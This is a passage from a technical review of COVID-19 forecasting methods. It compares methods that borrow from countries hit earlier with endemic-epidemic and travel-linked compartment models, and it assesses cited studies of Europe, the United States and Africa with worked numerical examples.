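The test covered 45 countries with at least 10 million people, at least 30,000 cases by the end of 2020 and at least six other countries 14 days or more ahead of them in the epidemic. Forecasts for each country began when it reached 20,000 cases, and the last date forecast was 1 July 2021. The two competing models, a quadratic trend in the logarithm of total cases and an ARIMA(1,1,0) model, used only the last 28 days of the country's own data. The table gives mean absolute percentage errors for total cases 14 days ahead in the four countries that Medeiros and colleagues examined in detail.

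| Country | Latecomer method | ARIMA | Quadratic trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.94 | 6.40 | 4.86 |
| Chile | 3.99 | 5.22 | 4.09 |
| Mexico | 2.41 | 4.16 | 2.78 |
| Portugal | 5.18 | 4.17 | 6.83 |

These errors look small because they are measured against cumulative totals. If a country has a million cases and adds 100,000 in two weeks, a 3.94% error in the final total is about 43,000 cases, or 43% of the new ones.

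The four countries are also not typical. In the median country, the latecomer method's error was 17% higher than ARIMA's one day ahead, 9% lower five days ahead and 10% higher 14 days ahead. Its average error over all horizons was lower than ARIMA's in only 51% of countries, but lower than the quadratic trend's in 85%.

Averaging the latecomer and ARIMA forecasts worked better than using either alone. The average's error, measured relative to ARIMA's, was more than a fifth lower than the latecomer method's. In Portugal, the average had an error of 3.94% after 14 days, lower than that of either method. Data from countries hit earlier therefore seem to add information to a country's own record, but they are a poor replacement for it.

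An earlier version of the study, Medeiros, Street and colleagues (2021), covers only 2020. In Brazil, the quadratic trend was more accurate on most days, but the latecomer method had the lower average error because it was far better in the first 100 days, starting on 11 April, when the epidemic was accelerating most. In Portugal, too, the latecomer method's advantage was clearer in the first half of the test.

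### Utah between South Korea and Italy

When forecasters choose the comparison countries by hand, that choice can determine the forecast. Qeadan, Honda and colleagues (2020), in *Naive Forecast for COVID-19 in Utah*, projected the state's epidemic from those of South Korea, an example of strong containment, and Italy, an example of weak containment. They lined up the first seven consecutive days with new cases in each place, which put Utah 24 days behind South Korea and 20 behind Italy. Starting from Utah's 137 new cases on 4 April 2020, they applied the daily percentage changes that each country had reported after the matching date. They then fitted a growth curve to the reported and projected totals and extended it to the end of the outbreak.

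| | South Korean curve | Italian curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest daily count | 169 (already reached on 2 April) | about 250 |
| Total cases | 3,245 | 9,857 |
| End of the outbreak | end of May | end of August |

Both columns start from the same Utah data, about 1,570 cases, so the threefold difference in the total comes entirely from the choice of country. Qeadan and colleagues presented the two curves as roughly a best and a worst case, but the outcome could fall outside them, and the method gives no probability for either curve.

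The calculation is also sensitive to single-day counts, because multiplying the daily changes together leaves only the ratio between two days. Italy reported 3,590 cases on the day that matched 4 April and 6,557 six days later, so the forecast for Utah on 10 April is 137 × 6,557 / 3,590 = 250. South Korea reported 242 cases on its matching day but only 35 the day before, so shifting the alignment by one day would have made the South Korean forecast about seven times as high. The latecomer method is less sensitive to single-day counts because it fits 28 days of cumulative totals.

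Penalised regression would have chosen the comparison country by past fit instead of by hand, but a month of counts could not show whether Utah would later trace contacts as South Korea had. Qeadan and colleagues noted that Utah had been slow to start large-scale testing and that its rules differed between cities. They also noted that South Korea is geographically isolated, while Utah is a transport hub with open borders to its neighbours.

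### Why the guide need not be a neighbour

The latecomer method assumes only that the disease follows a similar course in different places. Medeiros and colleagues state that they are not claiming a causal link between countries, for example from German cases to Brazilian ones through travel.

The countries that LASSO selected in 2020 fit this reading. For Chile, it chose Singapore most often, in 69% of the 28-day windows. For Brazil, it chose Italy in 70% and Iran in 64%. For Mexico, it chose the United States in 67% and Iran almost as often, in 66%. For Portugal, it chose Iran, Italy, South Korea and Japan. It never chose Spain, Portugal's only land neighbour, probably because Spain's outbreak had started less than 14 days before Portugal's.

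A neighbour at the same stage as the late country is of little use here, because its next two weeks are also unknown. Its current infections may still matter, but using them requires a spatially linked model.

Selection does not show that a country is truly similar to the late country. No country appeared in more than 70% of any late country's windows, so the selected countries changed often. Cumulative curves on a log scale are smooth and rise together, so several candidates can fit 28 days almost equally well.

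### When an earlier country is a useful guide

The earlier country has to be at least as far ahead as the forecast horizon. With a 14-day lead, the forecaster has that country's actual counts for every day of a two-week forecast. If the lead is only five days, the forecaster also has to forecast the earlier country's counts for the other nine.

Policies have to be comparable too, although this matters less over short horizons. *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* (2021) describes wide differences in testing, restrictions and politics among six large Latin American countries. The latecomer method still did well in Brazil, Chile and Mexico, presumably because refitting absorbs steady differences. The method cannot predict a lockdown that the guide never had, and such decisions matter far more over the months covered by the Utah forecast.

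In early 2020 the virus was nearly the same everywhere and almost nobody was immune. Later, immunity differed between countries. If a case infects three others when everyone is susceptible, it infects 2.4 when 80% of people are susceptible and 1.5 when half are. Two countries with these different levels of susceptibility would have very different waves, even with the same variant and the same restrictions.

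Medeiros and colleagues tested part of this concern by checking whether the method's error relative to ARIMA changed as more people were fully vaccinated. In most countries they found no relationship. But the test ended in mid-2021 and measured only relative error, so it would miss a change that harmed both models equally. Also, because the method counts days from the 100th case, the lag between two countries never changes. In June 2021 it still paired Brazil with France fourteen days earlier, although by then the two countries' waves depended on much more than when their first outbreaks had begun.

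Matching individual waves avoids assuming a fixed lag between countries. In *"Back to the future" projections for COVID-19 surges*, Rao, Liu and Díaz-Pachón (2024) took a country's latest wave and found the country whose earlier wave had the most similar shape. They fitted a model of susceptible, infected and recovered people to that second country's next wave, then used the fitted transmission and recovery rates to forecast the first country's next wave. On data from January 2020 to September 2021, the method predicted the peak of the next wave to within ten days in seven of the eleven countries that had one. The comparison with conventional models favours the method, because Rao and colleagues selected these countries for having a second wave and the conventional models could only extend the current decline.

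Data from countries hit earlier are less useful when the virus changes. Rao and colleagues projected that India's second wave would peak at about 50,000 daily cases, but the Delta variant drove reported daily cases above 400,000. They argue that the projection was accurate for the roughly 10% of cases caused by older variants. A health ministry also needed a forecast of the other 90%, but no country hit earlier had been through a Delta wave.

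Omicron removed most of the delay between countries' epidemics. The World Health Organization (WHO) designated it a variant of concern on 26 November 2021, and WHO's *Enhancing response to Omicron (COVID-19 variant B.1.1.529)* (2022) reported it in 149 countries by 6 January 2022. Two weeks later, WHO (2022) counted 171. *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (2023) concludes that Omicron had probably spread internationally before it was detected, and that epidemics outside the country of first detection soon became major sources of the cases entering England.

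South Africa's Omicron wave was still a few weeks ahead. In the last week of December 2021, its reported cases fell by 48%, while they rose by 51% in the United Kingdom and 92% in the United States. A forecaster in London could have learned that an Omicron wave might start to fall quickly, but South Africa was a poor guide to how high cases would rise. Its Omicron peak was similar to its Delta peak, whereas by early January average daily cases had reached 232% of the previous record in the United States, 306% in the United Kingdom and 409% in France. Differences in testing may explain some of this gap. Hanage and Bhattacharyya (2021) gave a similar warning about using South Africa to predict severity elsewhere, noting that its population is relatively young.

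The speed of the change was also a problem for models that learn from recent weeks. In Arizona, Omicron went from 10% to 90% of cases in 17 days, compared with 41 for Delta, according to *Baseline Sequencing Surveillance of Public Clinical Testing, Hospitals, and Community Wastewater*. A 28-day window ending as Omicron took over would have contained mostly Delta cases, so the relation between countries estimated from it would already have been out of date.

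Forecasters can still learn from past waves if they stop relying on a few countries that happen to be ahead. In *Learning from the past*, Morel, Morel and Alvarez (2023) built a library of 27,418 overlapping 56-day stretches of case data from 61 countries and regions. They find the 121 stretches whose first four weeks best match a country's last four, and forecast the median of what followed. They submitted forecasts to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub between August 2022 and March 2023, and compared them with a baseline that repeats the last value. Their weighted interval score, where lower is better, was 0.65 times the baseline's at one week ahead, 0.89 times at three weeks and 1.08 times at four weeks.

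The advantage may fade because similar curves can later diverge. In May 2022, the closest matches for France, the United Kingdom and the United States included curves from Romania, Hungary and Italy at the end of 2021. Those curves had looked almost the same for four weeks before Omicron arrived and cases soared.

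## Neighbour effects in models of case counts

Spatially linked models try to estimate how many infections are caused by infected people crossing the border from neighbouring countries. Such crossings may occur even when a neighbour is at the same stage of its outbreak, so that its case counts can't help a forecaster see what comes next. For COVID-19, many researchers have used the endemic-epidemic model, which Leonhard Held and colleagues introduced in 2005 for counts of infectious diseases in several areas. It needs only case counts and a map, so it is simpler to apply than models that simulate how people move.

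### Three sources of expected cases

Meyer and Held (2014), in *Power-law models for infectious disease spread*, write the expected number of cases in area *i* in week *t* as a sum of three terms. Applied to countries, and without a factor for population in the first term, the formula is

*μ*ᵢₜ = *ν*ᵢₜ + *λ*ᵢₜ*Y*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + *φ*ᵢₜ Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*Y*ⱼ,ₜ₋₁,

where *Y* is the number of reported cases and the sum covers every country *j* other than *i*.

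The background term *ν* covers cases that do not follow from last week's counts in any of the countries, such as infections brought in from places outside the data set. Researchers call it the endemic component, although Giuliani, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling and predicting the spatio-temporal spread of COVID-19 in Italy*, note that the name does not imply that the disease is endemic.

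The next term multiplies the country's own cases in the previous week by *λ*. The last term is a weighted sum of cases in other countries. The weight *w*ⱼᵢ is the share of country *j*'s influence that goes to country *i*, and *φ* sets how strongly country *i* responds to infections abroad. The weights from each country add up to one, so a country with eight neighbours divides its influence among them.

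All three coefficients can depend on the season, testing or vaccination. Each country can also have its own values, drawn from a common distribution as in partial pooling. Setting *φ* to zero removes the links and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but few COVID-19 studies have compared the two versions.

Case counts vary around the expected number *μ* with variance *μ* + *ψμ*², where *ψ* is estimated from the data. If the expected number is 1,000 and *ψ* is 0.05, the standard deviation is about 226 cases, compared with about 32 if infections were independent random events.

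### One parameter instead of 992 weights

With 32 countries, the model needs 32 × 31 = 992 weights, one for each country's possible effect on each of the others. Two years of weekly counts provide 3,328 observations, a little more than three per weight. The counts also tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate one neighbour's influence from another's. Bracher and Held (2020), in *Endemic-epidemic models with discrete-time serial interval distributions for infectious disease prediction*, report that estimating all the weights freely is usually unstable in practice. The linear panel model for the G7 also had too many coefficients for its data.

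Meyer and Held replace the free weights with a power law, *w*ⱼᵢ = *o*ⱼᵢ^(−*d*), and then rescale them. Here *o* is the number of borders crossed on the shortest route between two areas, and *d* is the only parameter to estimate. Spain is one border from Portugal, France two and Germany three. If *d* is zero, all areas have equal influence, and if it is very large, only direct neighbours have influence.

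For influenza in 140 districts of southern Germany from 2001 to 2008, Meyer and Held estimated *d* at 1.80, with an interval from 1.61 to 2.01. At that value, an area two steps away has 29% of the influence of a direct neighbour before rescaling, and an area three steps away has 14%. They chose the power law because it describes how far people travel. To check it, they estimated a separate weight for each number of steps up to six, and these weights fell steadily and stayed close to the power-law curve.

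The power law fitted past data much better than a model with direct neighbours only, raising the penalised log-likelihood by 263 points with one extra parameter. In one-week-ahead forecasts for the last 104 weeks, the power law also had lower average errors on both measures that Meyer and Held used, but the difference was statistically significant on only one.

The neighbour term also depended on the population of the receiving district. Doubling the population raised the number of imported cases by about 69%, which makes sense because large cities attract more visitors.

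Border steps are a crude measure of contact between countries. Iceland and Malta have no land borders, so their distance from other countries is undefined, and the measure leaves out travel through major airports. Distances between the centres of countries would solve the first problem, but they depend on each country's size and shape. Weights based on travel data would solve both problems, but they may not produce better forecasts. Meyer and Held cite a study of influenza in northern Norway in which power-law weights predicted cases better than traffic data did.

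Weights based on borders also ignore differences in testing. If Slovenia had a neighbour that detected as small a share of its infections as Albania, the correct weight for the neighbour's cases in Slovenia's model would be almost seven times the weight under equal detection. The correct weight for Slovenia's cases in the neighbour's model would be about a seventh of the weight under equal detection. The coefficient *φ* can adjust for testing in the receiving country but not in the country the cases come from.

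### Using several past weeks

The formula above uses only last week's counts, as if every infected person passed on the virus exactly one week later. In reality the delay varies, and some cases lead to others two or three weeks later. Bracher and Held therefore replace last week's count with a weighted average of several past weeks,

*u*₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + *u*₂*Y*ₜ₋₂ + … + *u*ₚ*Y*ₜ₋ₚ,

in which the weights *u* are positive and add up to one. They use the same weights for an area's own cases and for its neighbours' cases.

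Estimating each weight separately can again be unstable, so Bracher and Held make the weights follow a curve with a single parameter *κ*. With geometric weights, each week counts for 1 − *κ* times as much as the week after it. If *κ* is 0.7 and the model looks back three weeks, the weights are 0.72, 0.22 and 0.06. For a country with 1,000 cases last week, 600 the week before and 400 before that, the weighted average is about 875. Averaging makes the forecast react less to a single unusual week, but also more slowly to a real acceleration. For daily data, a curve that first rises and then falls is more suitable, because people rarely infect others on the day they catch the virus.

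Longer memory also helps when a surveillance system misses many infections, because last week's count is then a noisy measure of last week's epidemic and earlier counts add information. Bracher and Held found that the extra weeks considerably improved forecasts of dengue in San Juan and of viral gastroenteritis in the twelve districts of Berlin. They warn that the estimated weights may not match the actual delay between infections, since under-reporting and weather also affect the weights.

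### Why neighbours matter most at the start of a wave

Suppose a country's own multiplier is 0.9, the background term is zero, and a neighbour has 10,000 cases and a weight of 0.01 (*φ* and *w* combined). The neighbour then adds 100 cases next week, however many the country already has.

- If the country has 1,000 cases, the model expects 900 + 100 = 1,000 next week, and the neighbour supplies 10% of them.
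- If the country has 20 cases, the model expects 18 + 100 = 118, and the neighbour supplies 85%.

The neighbour accounts for more than half of next week's cases when the country has fewer than about 111 of its own. Neighbours therefore matter most when a country has few cases and its neighbours have many, as at the start of a wave.

This phase passes quickly if the virus is spreading locally. The table again starts from 20 cases, but the own multiplier is now 1.3, so each week's cases produce 1.3 times as many the next week. The neighbour stays at 10,000 cases.

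| Week | Expected cases | Share supplied by the neighbour that week | Expected cases without the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 79% | 26 |
| 2 | 264 | 38% | 34 |
| 3 | 443 | 23% | 44 |
| 4 | 676 | 15% | 57 |

A forecaster who ignored the neighbour from the start would expect 57 cases in week 4 instead of 676. One who ignored it only from week 4 onwards would be just 10% too low for week 5, because the 676 cases already include the earlier imported infections and the local cases they led to.

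A separate model can also account for steady imports, even though it doesn't use the neighbour's data. In the example with 1,000 cases, the count stays at 1,000 each week because 100 imported cases make up for the local decline. A separate model fitted to this flat series would forecast 1,000, the same as the linked model. The two forecasts differ only when the neighbour's case count changes. If it doubles to 20,000, the linked model forecasts 1,100 while the separate model still forecasts 1,000. For longer horizons, the linked model also has to forecast the neighbour's cases, and errors in that forecast carry over.

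These results depend on adding the neighbour's contribution to the country's own. Some models multiply the two instead, by adding their logarithms. Doubling the neighbour's cases then raises the forecast by the same percentage whether the country has 20 cases or 20,000, so neighbours have no greater proportional effect at the start of a wave than later.

### Shared causes that look like spread

A positive neighbour term does not prove that infections crossed a border. Countries close to each other often have similar weather, get the same variant at about the same time and impose similar restrictions, so their cases would rise together even if nobody travelled between them.

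Suppose no infections cross the border between two countries, but a common cause, such as the arrival of winter, changes weekly growth in both by the same amount. This change has a standard deviation of 0.2 and lasts into the next week. Each country's reported growth also contains its own random noise, with the same standard deviation. The best forecast from one country's data alone is half its latest growth rate. With data from both countries, the best forecast for either is one third of the sum of their latest growth rates, so the neighbour gets as much weight as the country itself. The typical error in estimating the common cause falls from 0.141 to 0.115.

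The improvement is real, so its source may not matter to a forecaster. But data from any country affected by the same cause can provide it, not just data from a neighbour, and it will disappear if the common cause does. The common cause is a bigger problem for estimates of what a border closure would achieve, because they assume that the closure would prevent the infections attributed to the neighbour term.

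Countries that are far apart can also have similar case curves. *Spread and seasonality of COVID-19 pandemic confirmed cases in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and Senegal had similar patterns of spread until December 2020. The first two share a border, but Senegal is thousands of kilometres away.

Forecasters can test for a common cause by adding a term for each week that is the same in all countries. If the neighbour term then no longer improves forecasts, its earlier improvement probably came from something that all the countries shared. Shuffling the links, as described at the start, also tests for a common cause. Genetic sequencing of virus samples gives more direct evidence of where infections came from, but few countries sequenced enough samples to attribute their weekly cases.

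### Italian provinces in the first wave

Giuliani and colleagues fitted the endemic-epidemic model to daily cases in Italy's provinces from 26 February to 31 May 2020. In the model, only provinces that shared a border could influence each other. Nationally, the three terms contributed roughly equal numbers of cases, but their shares differed greatly between provinces. In Lodi, where Italy's outbreak was first detected, the province's own earlier cases accounted for most cases. In nearby Cremona and Bergamo, neighbouring provinces accounted for a large part. In most of the south, the background term accounted for nearly all cases.

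That last result is weak evidence of how southern Italians caught the virus, because the background term in this model changes over time and can follow the national rise and fall in cases whatever their origin. The division of cases among the model's terms also depends on the choice of weights. When Meyer and Held let their influenza model include spread beyond adjacent districts, the background share fell markedly, because the model could then attribute cases to more distant districts.

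Giuliani and colleagues interpret their results as strong evidence that strict local measures limited the spread to nearby areas. They report that the cases attributed to neighbours fell by 66% in Cremona and Bergamo between the start of the national lockdown on 11 March and the end of May. But the lockdown reduced infections everywhere, so these cases would have fallen even if people had kept moving between provinces.

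Their forecasting test covered a single day. Using data up to 30 May, the model predicted 358 cases in Italy for 31 May, and the country reported 354. Errors in individual provinces can cancel out in a national total, and the published provincial errors are too inconsistent to show whether they did. If the median absolute error were 239, as reported, at least half the provincial forecasts would be off by 239 or more, and the root mean squared error would be at least 169. The reported figure is 51. Even an error of 51 would be large, since the average province had only three or four cases that day.

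### English local authorities during the Alpha wave

The Alpha variant suits models with spatial links because it emerged in Kent and Essex in late 2020 and then spread outwards. *A spatio-temporal autoregressive model for monitoring and predicting COVID infection rates* (Congdon, 2022) models weekly cases in 144 local authorities in London and the south and east of England, from July 2020 to early February 2021. One version gives each area its own constant multipliers for local and neighbouring cases. Another also lets the multipliers rise and fall from week to week, together across all areas.

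Congdon tested both on week 24, the peak of the wave, and on week 29, when cases were falling fast. The table shows the ranked probability score, which measures error in probability forecasts, so lower is better.

| Data and forecast | Constant multipliers | Multipliers that change weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to weeks 1–23 | 475,698 | 311,565 |
| Forecast for week 24 | 131,700 | 133,559 |
| Fit to weeks 1–28 | 1,123,105 | 559,265 |
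| Forecast for week 29 | 59,610 | 27,850 |

The flexible model fitted past data much better both times, but it forecast better only during the decline. At the peak its average score was slightly worse, although its median score was about a fifth lower (lower is better). Its 95% interval for total cases that week ran from about 105,000 to 449,000, which contained the outcome of 210,099 but would have been too wide to be of much use for planning. During the decline, the model with constant multipliers predicted about 73,000 cases when only 42,987 occurred, because it had been fitted to data from months of growth.

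Changes affecting the whole region therefore seem to have mattered a great deal, but the study cannot show how much the links between areas mattered, because all four versions of the model included neighbouring cases. Adding neighbours of neighbours improved neither the fit nor the forecast for week 24, and replacing the sum with a sum of logarithms made both somewhat worse.

### Counties in South Carolina

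In *Evaluation of predictive capability of Bayesian spatio-temporal models for Covid-19 spread*, Lawson (2023) came closer to testing the neighbour term. He compared two models of daily cases in the 46 counties of South Carolina between March 2020 and February 2021. The simple model used only each county's own cases on the previous day. The full model added the previous day's total cases in neighbouring counties and three measures of deprivation. Lawson refitted both models on 28 dates and forecast one day ahead.

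The simple model was more accurate during the first wave, particularly between days 20 and 50, in late March and April 2020. From about day 100, in mid-June, the full model was usually more accurate, especially around the peaks of waves, when both models made their largest errors. The example with 20 cases would lead us to expect the opposite.

Several explanations are possible. The full model adds logarithms, so it gives neighbours no extra influence when local counts are low. It also had more coefficients to estimate from a few weeks of data. The first infections may have come from other states rather than neighbouring counties. Lawson cites poor early data and deprivation effects that may not yet have been visible. The cause of the later advantage is also unclear, because deprivation could account for part of it.

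The comparison also slightly favours the full model, because Lawson chose it for having fitted the whole period best in earlier work, which nobody could have known at the time. He warns that a good fit does not guarantee good forecasts, partly because models can closely reproduce past peaks by using random effects for individual days, and those effects cannot be predicted.

Models can also use data from neighbouring areas to reduce noise without assuming that the areas infect each other. Hossain, Goyal and colleagues did this for the same 46 counties in *Machine Learning and Probabilistic Approaches for Forecasting COVID-19 Transmission and Cases* (2025). They first estimated each county's reproduction number, then smoothed the estimates using those of nearby counties and data on age, income and other characteristics. This works like partial pooling, except that location also determines which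 counties share information. They then forecast the reproduction number with machine-learning models trained on all counties and converted the forecasts into cases.

XGBoost and random forests, both based on decision trees, forecast cases better with smoothed estimates between November 2020 and February 2021, but better without them between December 2022 and March 2023. The combined forecast, which averaged models with and without smoothing, beat the standard package EpiNow2 in both periods. Three weeks ahead, its agreement with weekly cases was 81.0% in the first period and 74.8% in the second, compared with 67.6% and 66.2% for EpiNow2. But the combined forecast also gained from pooling 46 counties and averaging several models, so the improvement was not due to smoothing alone.

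Hossain and colleagues scored forecasts of the reproduction number against their own smoothed estimates, which makes the forecasts look better than they should. In the second period, the combined forecast one week ahead agreed with the smoothed estimates 7.1% better than EpiNow2 did, but only about 1.4% better with the unsmoothed estimates.

### France, Czechia and Italy against a combined forecast

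Robert, Chapman and colleagues (2024) ran the most demanding regional test, reported in *Predicting subnational incidence of COVID-19 cases and deaths in EU countries*. They fitted an endemic-epidemic model separately for each of three countries, using data on small regions starting in September 2020. In France and Czechia they also divided cases into nine age groups. Power-law weights linked regions up to five borders apart, and other inputs included vaccination, testing, variants, season and past infections. The team forecast up to four weeks ahead from 25 weekly dates between 29 October 2022 and 22 April 2023.

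They then added up the regional forecasts and compared the national totals with the combined forecast of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The table gives the median weighted interval score of the regional model divided by that of the combined forecast, so a value below 1 means the regional model did better.

| Country | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
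| France | 0.96 | 1.23 | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| Italy | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The regional model had a lower median score than the combined forecast at every horizon in Czechia and Italy, but only one week ahead in France. These comparisons are rough because results varied greatly between dates. In Czechia, for example, the combined forecast was better between January and March 2023. Robert and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the two had similar accuracy.

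The main weakness was overconfidence, particularly in France, where the national forecast adds up 846 groups (94 regions times nine age groups). For a given week, the model treats random errors in different groups as independent, so they nearly cancel in the total. Independent errors of 50% in each of 846 equal groups would produce an error of only 1.7% in the total. But a change in behaviour or testing moves case counts in many regions in the same direction. The panel forecasts of April 2020 also missed this shared error.

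Robert and colleagues also compared their model with a simpler version that left out the links between regions, all the other inputs, the seasonal terms and the differences between age groups. Two weeks ahead, the full model reduced the median error for local forecasts by an average of 37% across the three countries, but this is the joint gain from everything the simpler version left out. The researchers cite an earlier study of northern Italy in which models with linked regions outperformed models with independent ones, but caution that a model with so many parameters may not suit the early stages of an outbreak, which is when links should help most.

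### From regions to countries

Results for regions may not hold for countries. People commute between counties every day, while governments closed many national borders in 2020. A country is also usually larger than a county, so a smaller share of its residents' contacts are across the border. Regions of one country usually have the same testing rules and restrictions, which makes their counts easier to compare but also means the counts can rise and fall together even when infections aren't spreading between regions.

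The European study's model includes a background term for infections from abroad, which depends partly on recent cases in the rest of Europe. When Robert and colleagues set this term to zero, as if a country had closed its borders completely, the four-week forecasts barely changed. That fits the arithmetic above, since the virus was already circulating widely in all three countries. But this evidence is indirect, because it comes from a simulation that was not tested against a real border closure.

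Ssentongo, Fronterre and colleagues (2021), in *Pan-African evolution of within- and between-country COVID-19 dynamics*, used the endemic-epidemic model to link daily cases directly across 46 countries of mainland Africa up to August 2020. They weighted the links between countries by a power law of the number of borders separating them. They tested models with up to 14 past days of cases, and seven days gave the best fit. Including countries beyond direct neighbours also improved the fit. They left out six island nations because the model could not link them to the mainland.

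The neighbour term contributed few cases overall, but it contributed substantially in 13 of the 16 landlocked countries, including Uganda, Rwanda, Zambia and Lesotho. Ssentongo and colleagues attribute this to these countries' dependence on cross-border trade by road. Uganda, for instance, recorded many infections among truck drivers despite tighter controls.

Lesotho shows that neighbours can account for a large share of a country's cases even when the links are weak. Its estimated response to cases abroad was below the African average, yet a substantial part of its cases came from neighbours. South Africa surrounds it, and the southern region had reported more than half of the continent's cases. A small weight multiplied by a very large number of cases abroad can exceed a small country's own transmission, as in the example with 20 cases.

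The response to neighbours also varied much more between countries than the response to their own cases. A country one standard deviation above the average responded about 4.6 times as strongly as the average country to cases abroad, but only 1.3 times as strongly to its own. Some of this variation may come from testing. The contribution from neighbours doubled with each step up a five-level scale of how widely a country offered tests, so it was sixteen times as large at the highest level as at the lowest. The model may be measuring how well countries detect imported cases, since more testing does not bring more infected people across the border.

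Ssentongo and colleagues held out the last seven days of data to test their forecasts. Most outcomes fell within the forecast intervals, and a formal test found significant problems in only four countries (Burundi, Cameroon, Somalia and Botswana). Burundi and Botswana are among the landlocked countries where neighbours contributed most. One week is a short test, and even the simplest model they compared included the neighbour term, so the results do not show whether linking countries improved the forecasts.

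They also had no independent record of where people caught the virus, so they could not check the estimated shares. Rwanda is one of the 13 countries, yet a study of its districts, *Spatio-temporal dynamic of the COVID-19 epidemic and the impact of imported cases*, found that imported cases had a relatively small effect compared with local transmission. The shares are also uncertain because Tanzania, which borders five of the 13 (Burundi, Malawi, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia), stopped reporting new cases in late April 2020. After that, the model could attribute an infection brought from Tanzania only to another neighbour, to local spread or to the background term.

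## Links through travel and networks

The endemic-epidemic model estimates links between countries from case counts and a map. Forecasters who have data on flights, ferries and commuters can instead specify how many people move between each pair of countries and calculate how many infections those travellers carry. Graph neural networks can use the same data, but they learn from examples how to turn links into forecasts.

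### Compartment models joined by a travel matrix

A compartment model divides a population of size *N* into susceptible people (*S*), infectious people (*I*) and recovered people (*R*). Each day, *βSI*/*N* susceptible people become infectious and *μI* infectious people recover. The transmission rate *β* is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and *μ* is the share of infectious people who recover each day.

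For example, a country of 10 million might have 9 million susceptible and 100,000 infectious people, with a *β* of 0.3 and a *μ* of 0.2. In one day, 27,000 people would catch the virus and 20,000 would recover, so the number of infectious people would rise to 107,000. Growth stops once the susceptible share falls to 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. The model therefore produces a peak by itself, which an ARIMA model cannot do.

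The forecaster links countries by adding a matrix *G*, in which *G*ᵢⱼ is the number of people who travel from country *j* to country *i* each day. If 10,000 people a day arrive from a country where 1% of the population is infectious, about 100 of them are infectious. As in the endemic-epidemic model, infectious arrivals matter most at the start of a wave.

The travel statistics determine the relative size of the links, so the forecaster has to estimate only one or two scaling factors from case data.

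### Updating the model every week

Nobody can observe *β* or the number of susceptible people directly, and both change during an epidemic. Many forecasters estimate them with a Kalman filter. Each week, the model predicts cases, and the filter then corrects the model's state based on the prediction error.

Suppose the model predicts 1,000 cases with a standard deviation of 200, and the country reports 1,300 cases with a standard deviation of 100 for reporting noise. The filter gives the report a weight of 200²/(200² + 100²) = 0.8 and moves its estimate to 1,240. This is the partial pooling formula, with the model's prediction in place of the average over all countries.

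The filter also corrects unreported quantities such as *β*. It tracks how errors in the predicted cases correlate with errors in *β*. For example, a *β* that is too low usually produces too few predicted cases. Suppose the estimated reproduction number is 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the predicted cases. The extra 300 cases then raise it to 1.22. In a linked model, the filter also makes such corrections across borders, so a surprising count in Austria can change the estimate for Slovakia even in a week when Slovakia reports nothing.

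After each correction, the forecaster runs the model forward to forecast infections. Perini, Yamana and colleagues (2024) built a model of this kind for COVID-19 in *Modelling COVID-19 in the North American region with a metapopulation network*. However, the clearest comparison of linked and unlinked versions for European countries concerns another illness.

### Influenza-like illness in 28 countries

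In *Networked SIRS model with Kalman filter state estimation for epidemic monitoring*, Aalto, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) forecast influenza-like illness, not COVID-19. Doctors count cases by symptoms such as fever and cough, whichever virus causes them, so from 2020 some of these patients will have had COVID-19. The weekly data run from October 2014 to April 2024. In the model, recovered people become susceptible again, half of them within 60 days.

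The researchers compared three versions, which differ in how they calculate daily infections in country *i* and in what influences the country's transmission rate.

| Version | New infections per day | Influences on the transmission rate | Tuning parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | *β*ᵢ*S*ᵢ × *I*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ | a fixed value | 8 |
| Linked to the European average | *β*ᵢ*S*ᵢ × (*I*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ + *γ* Σⱼ*I*ⱼ/Σⱼ*N*ⱼ) | a fixed value and the average rate of all countries | 10 |
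| Detailed travel network | *β*ᵢ*S*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ × (*I*ᵢ + Σⱼ*G*ᵢⱼ*I*ⱼ/*N*ⱼ) | a fixed value and the rates of other countries, weighted by travel | 11 |

The second version gives every country the same extra term, the infectious share of all 28 populations multiplied by a factor *γ*. This requires population figures but no travel data. The third version uses air and ferry passengers, cross-border commuters and a rough estimate of other land traffic, based on the length of each border and the population density beside it. The resulting matrix stays the same for all ten years.

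Links between countries also affect each country's transmission rate. Every day the rate moves part of the way towards a reference value. In the linked versions, this value is a weighted average, with a weight of about 80% on the average rate of other countries and 20% on a fixed value. Suppose a country's rate corresponds to 1.0 new infections per case in a fully susceptible population, other countries average 1.5 and the fixed value is 1.2. The reference value is then 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If the country's rate moves a tenth of the remaining way each day, it reaches 1.23 after a week, even if the country's own counts haven't changed.

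The model also needs the share of infections that each country reports, because the number of people still susceptible determines how high a wave can go. If the modelled susceptible share falls below 40%, Aalto and colleagues take this as a sign that they set the reported share too low, so they raise it and rerun the last 12 weeks.

The researchers chose the tuning parameters that gave the lowest forecast error over the four seasons from 2014 to 2018, and tested the models on the six seasons from 2018 to 2024. The forecasts were for one to four weeks ahead. Error was the absolute difference between the square roots of the forecast and the outcome, which limits the influence of large countries and peaks. The baseline forecast repeated the last observed value.

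Over all ten seasons, the detailed network had 23% less error than the baseline, and the isolated models had about 17% less. The network's error was therefore about 7% lower than that of the isolated models. The version linked to the European average did almost as well as the detailed network. Both linked versions beat the isolated models in the test seasons, although all three improved less on the baseline there than in the fitting seasons. Fitting the models to all ten years did not remove this drop, so Aalto and colleagues attribute it to the pandemic rather than overfitting. Fitting to only two years gave similar accuracy.

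Around the peaks of waves, both linked versions reduced the baseline's error by up to 25%. The starts of waves were much harder to forecast, and the isolated models improved on the baseline by only 3.6%. The detailed network was clearly better than both other versions at this stage. In the 2017–18 season, for example, the wave reached the Baltic states later than the rest of Europe. The detailed network forecast the start of the Latvian wave accurately, while the other two versions predicted a start that was too low or at the wrong time.

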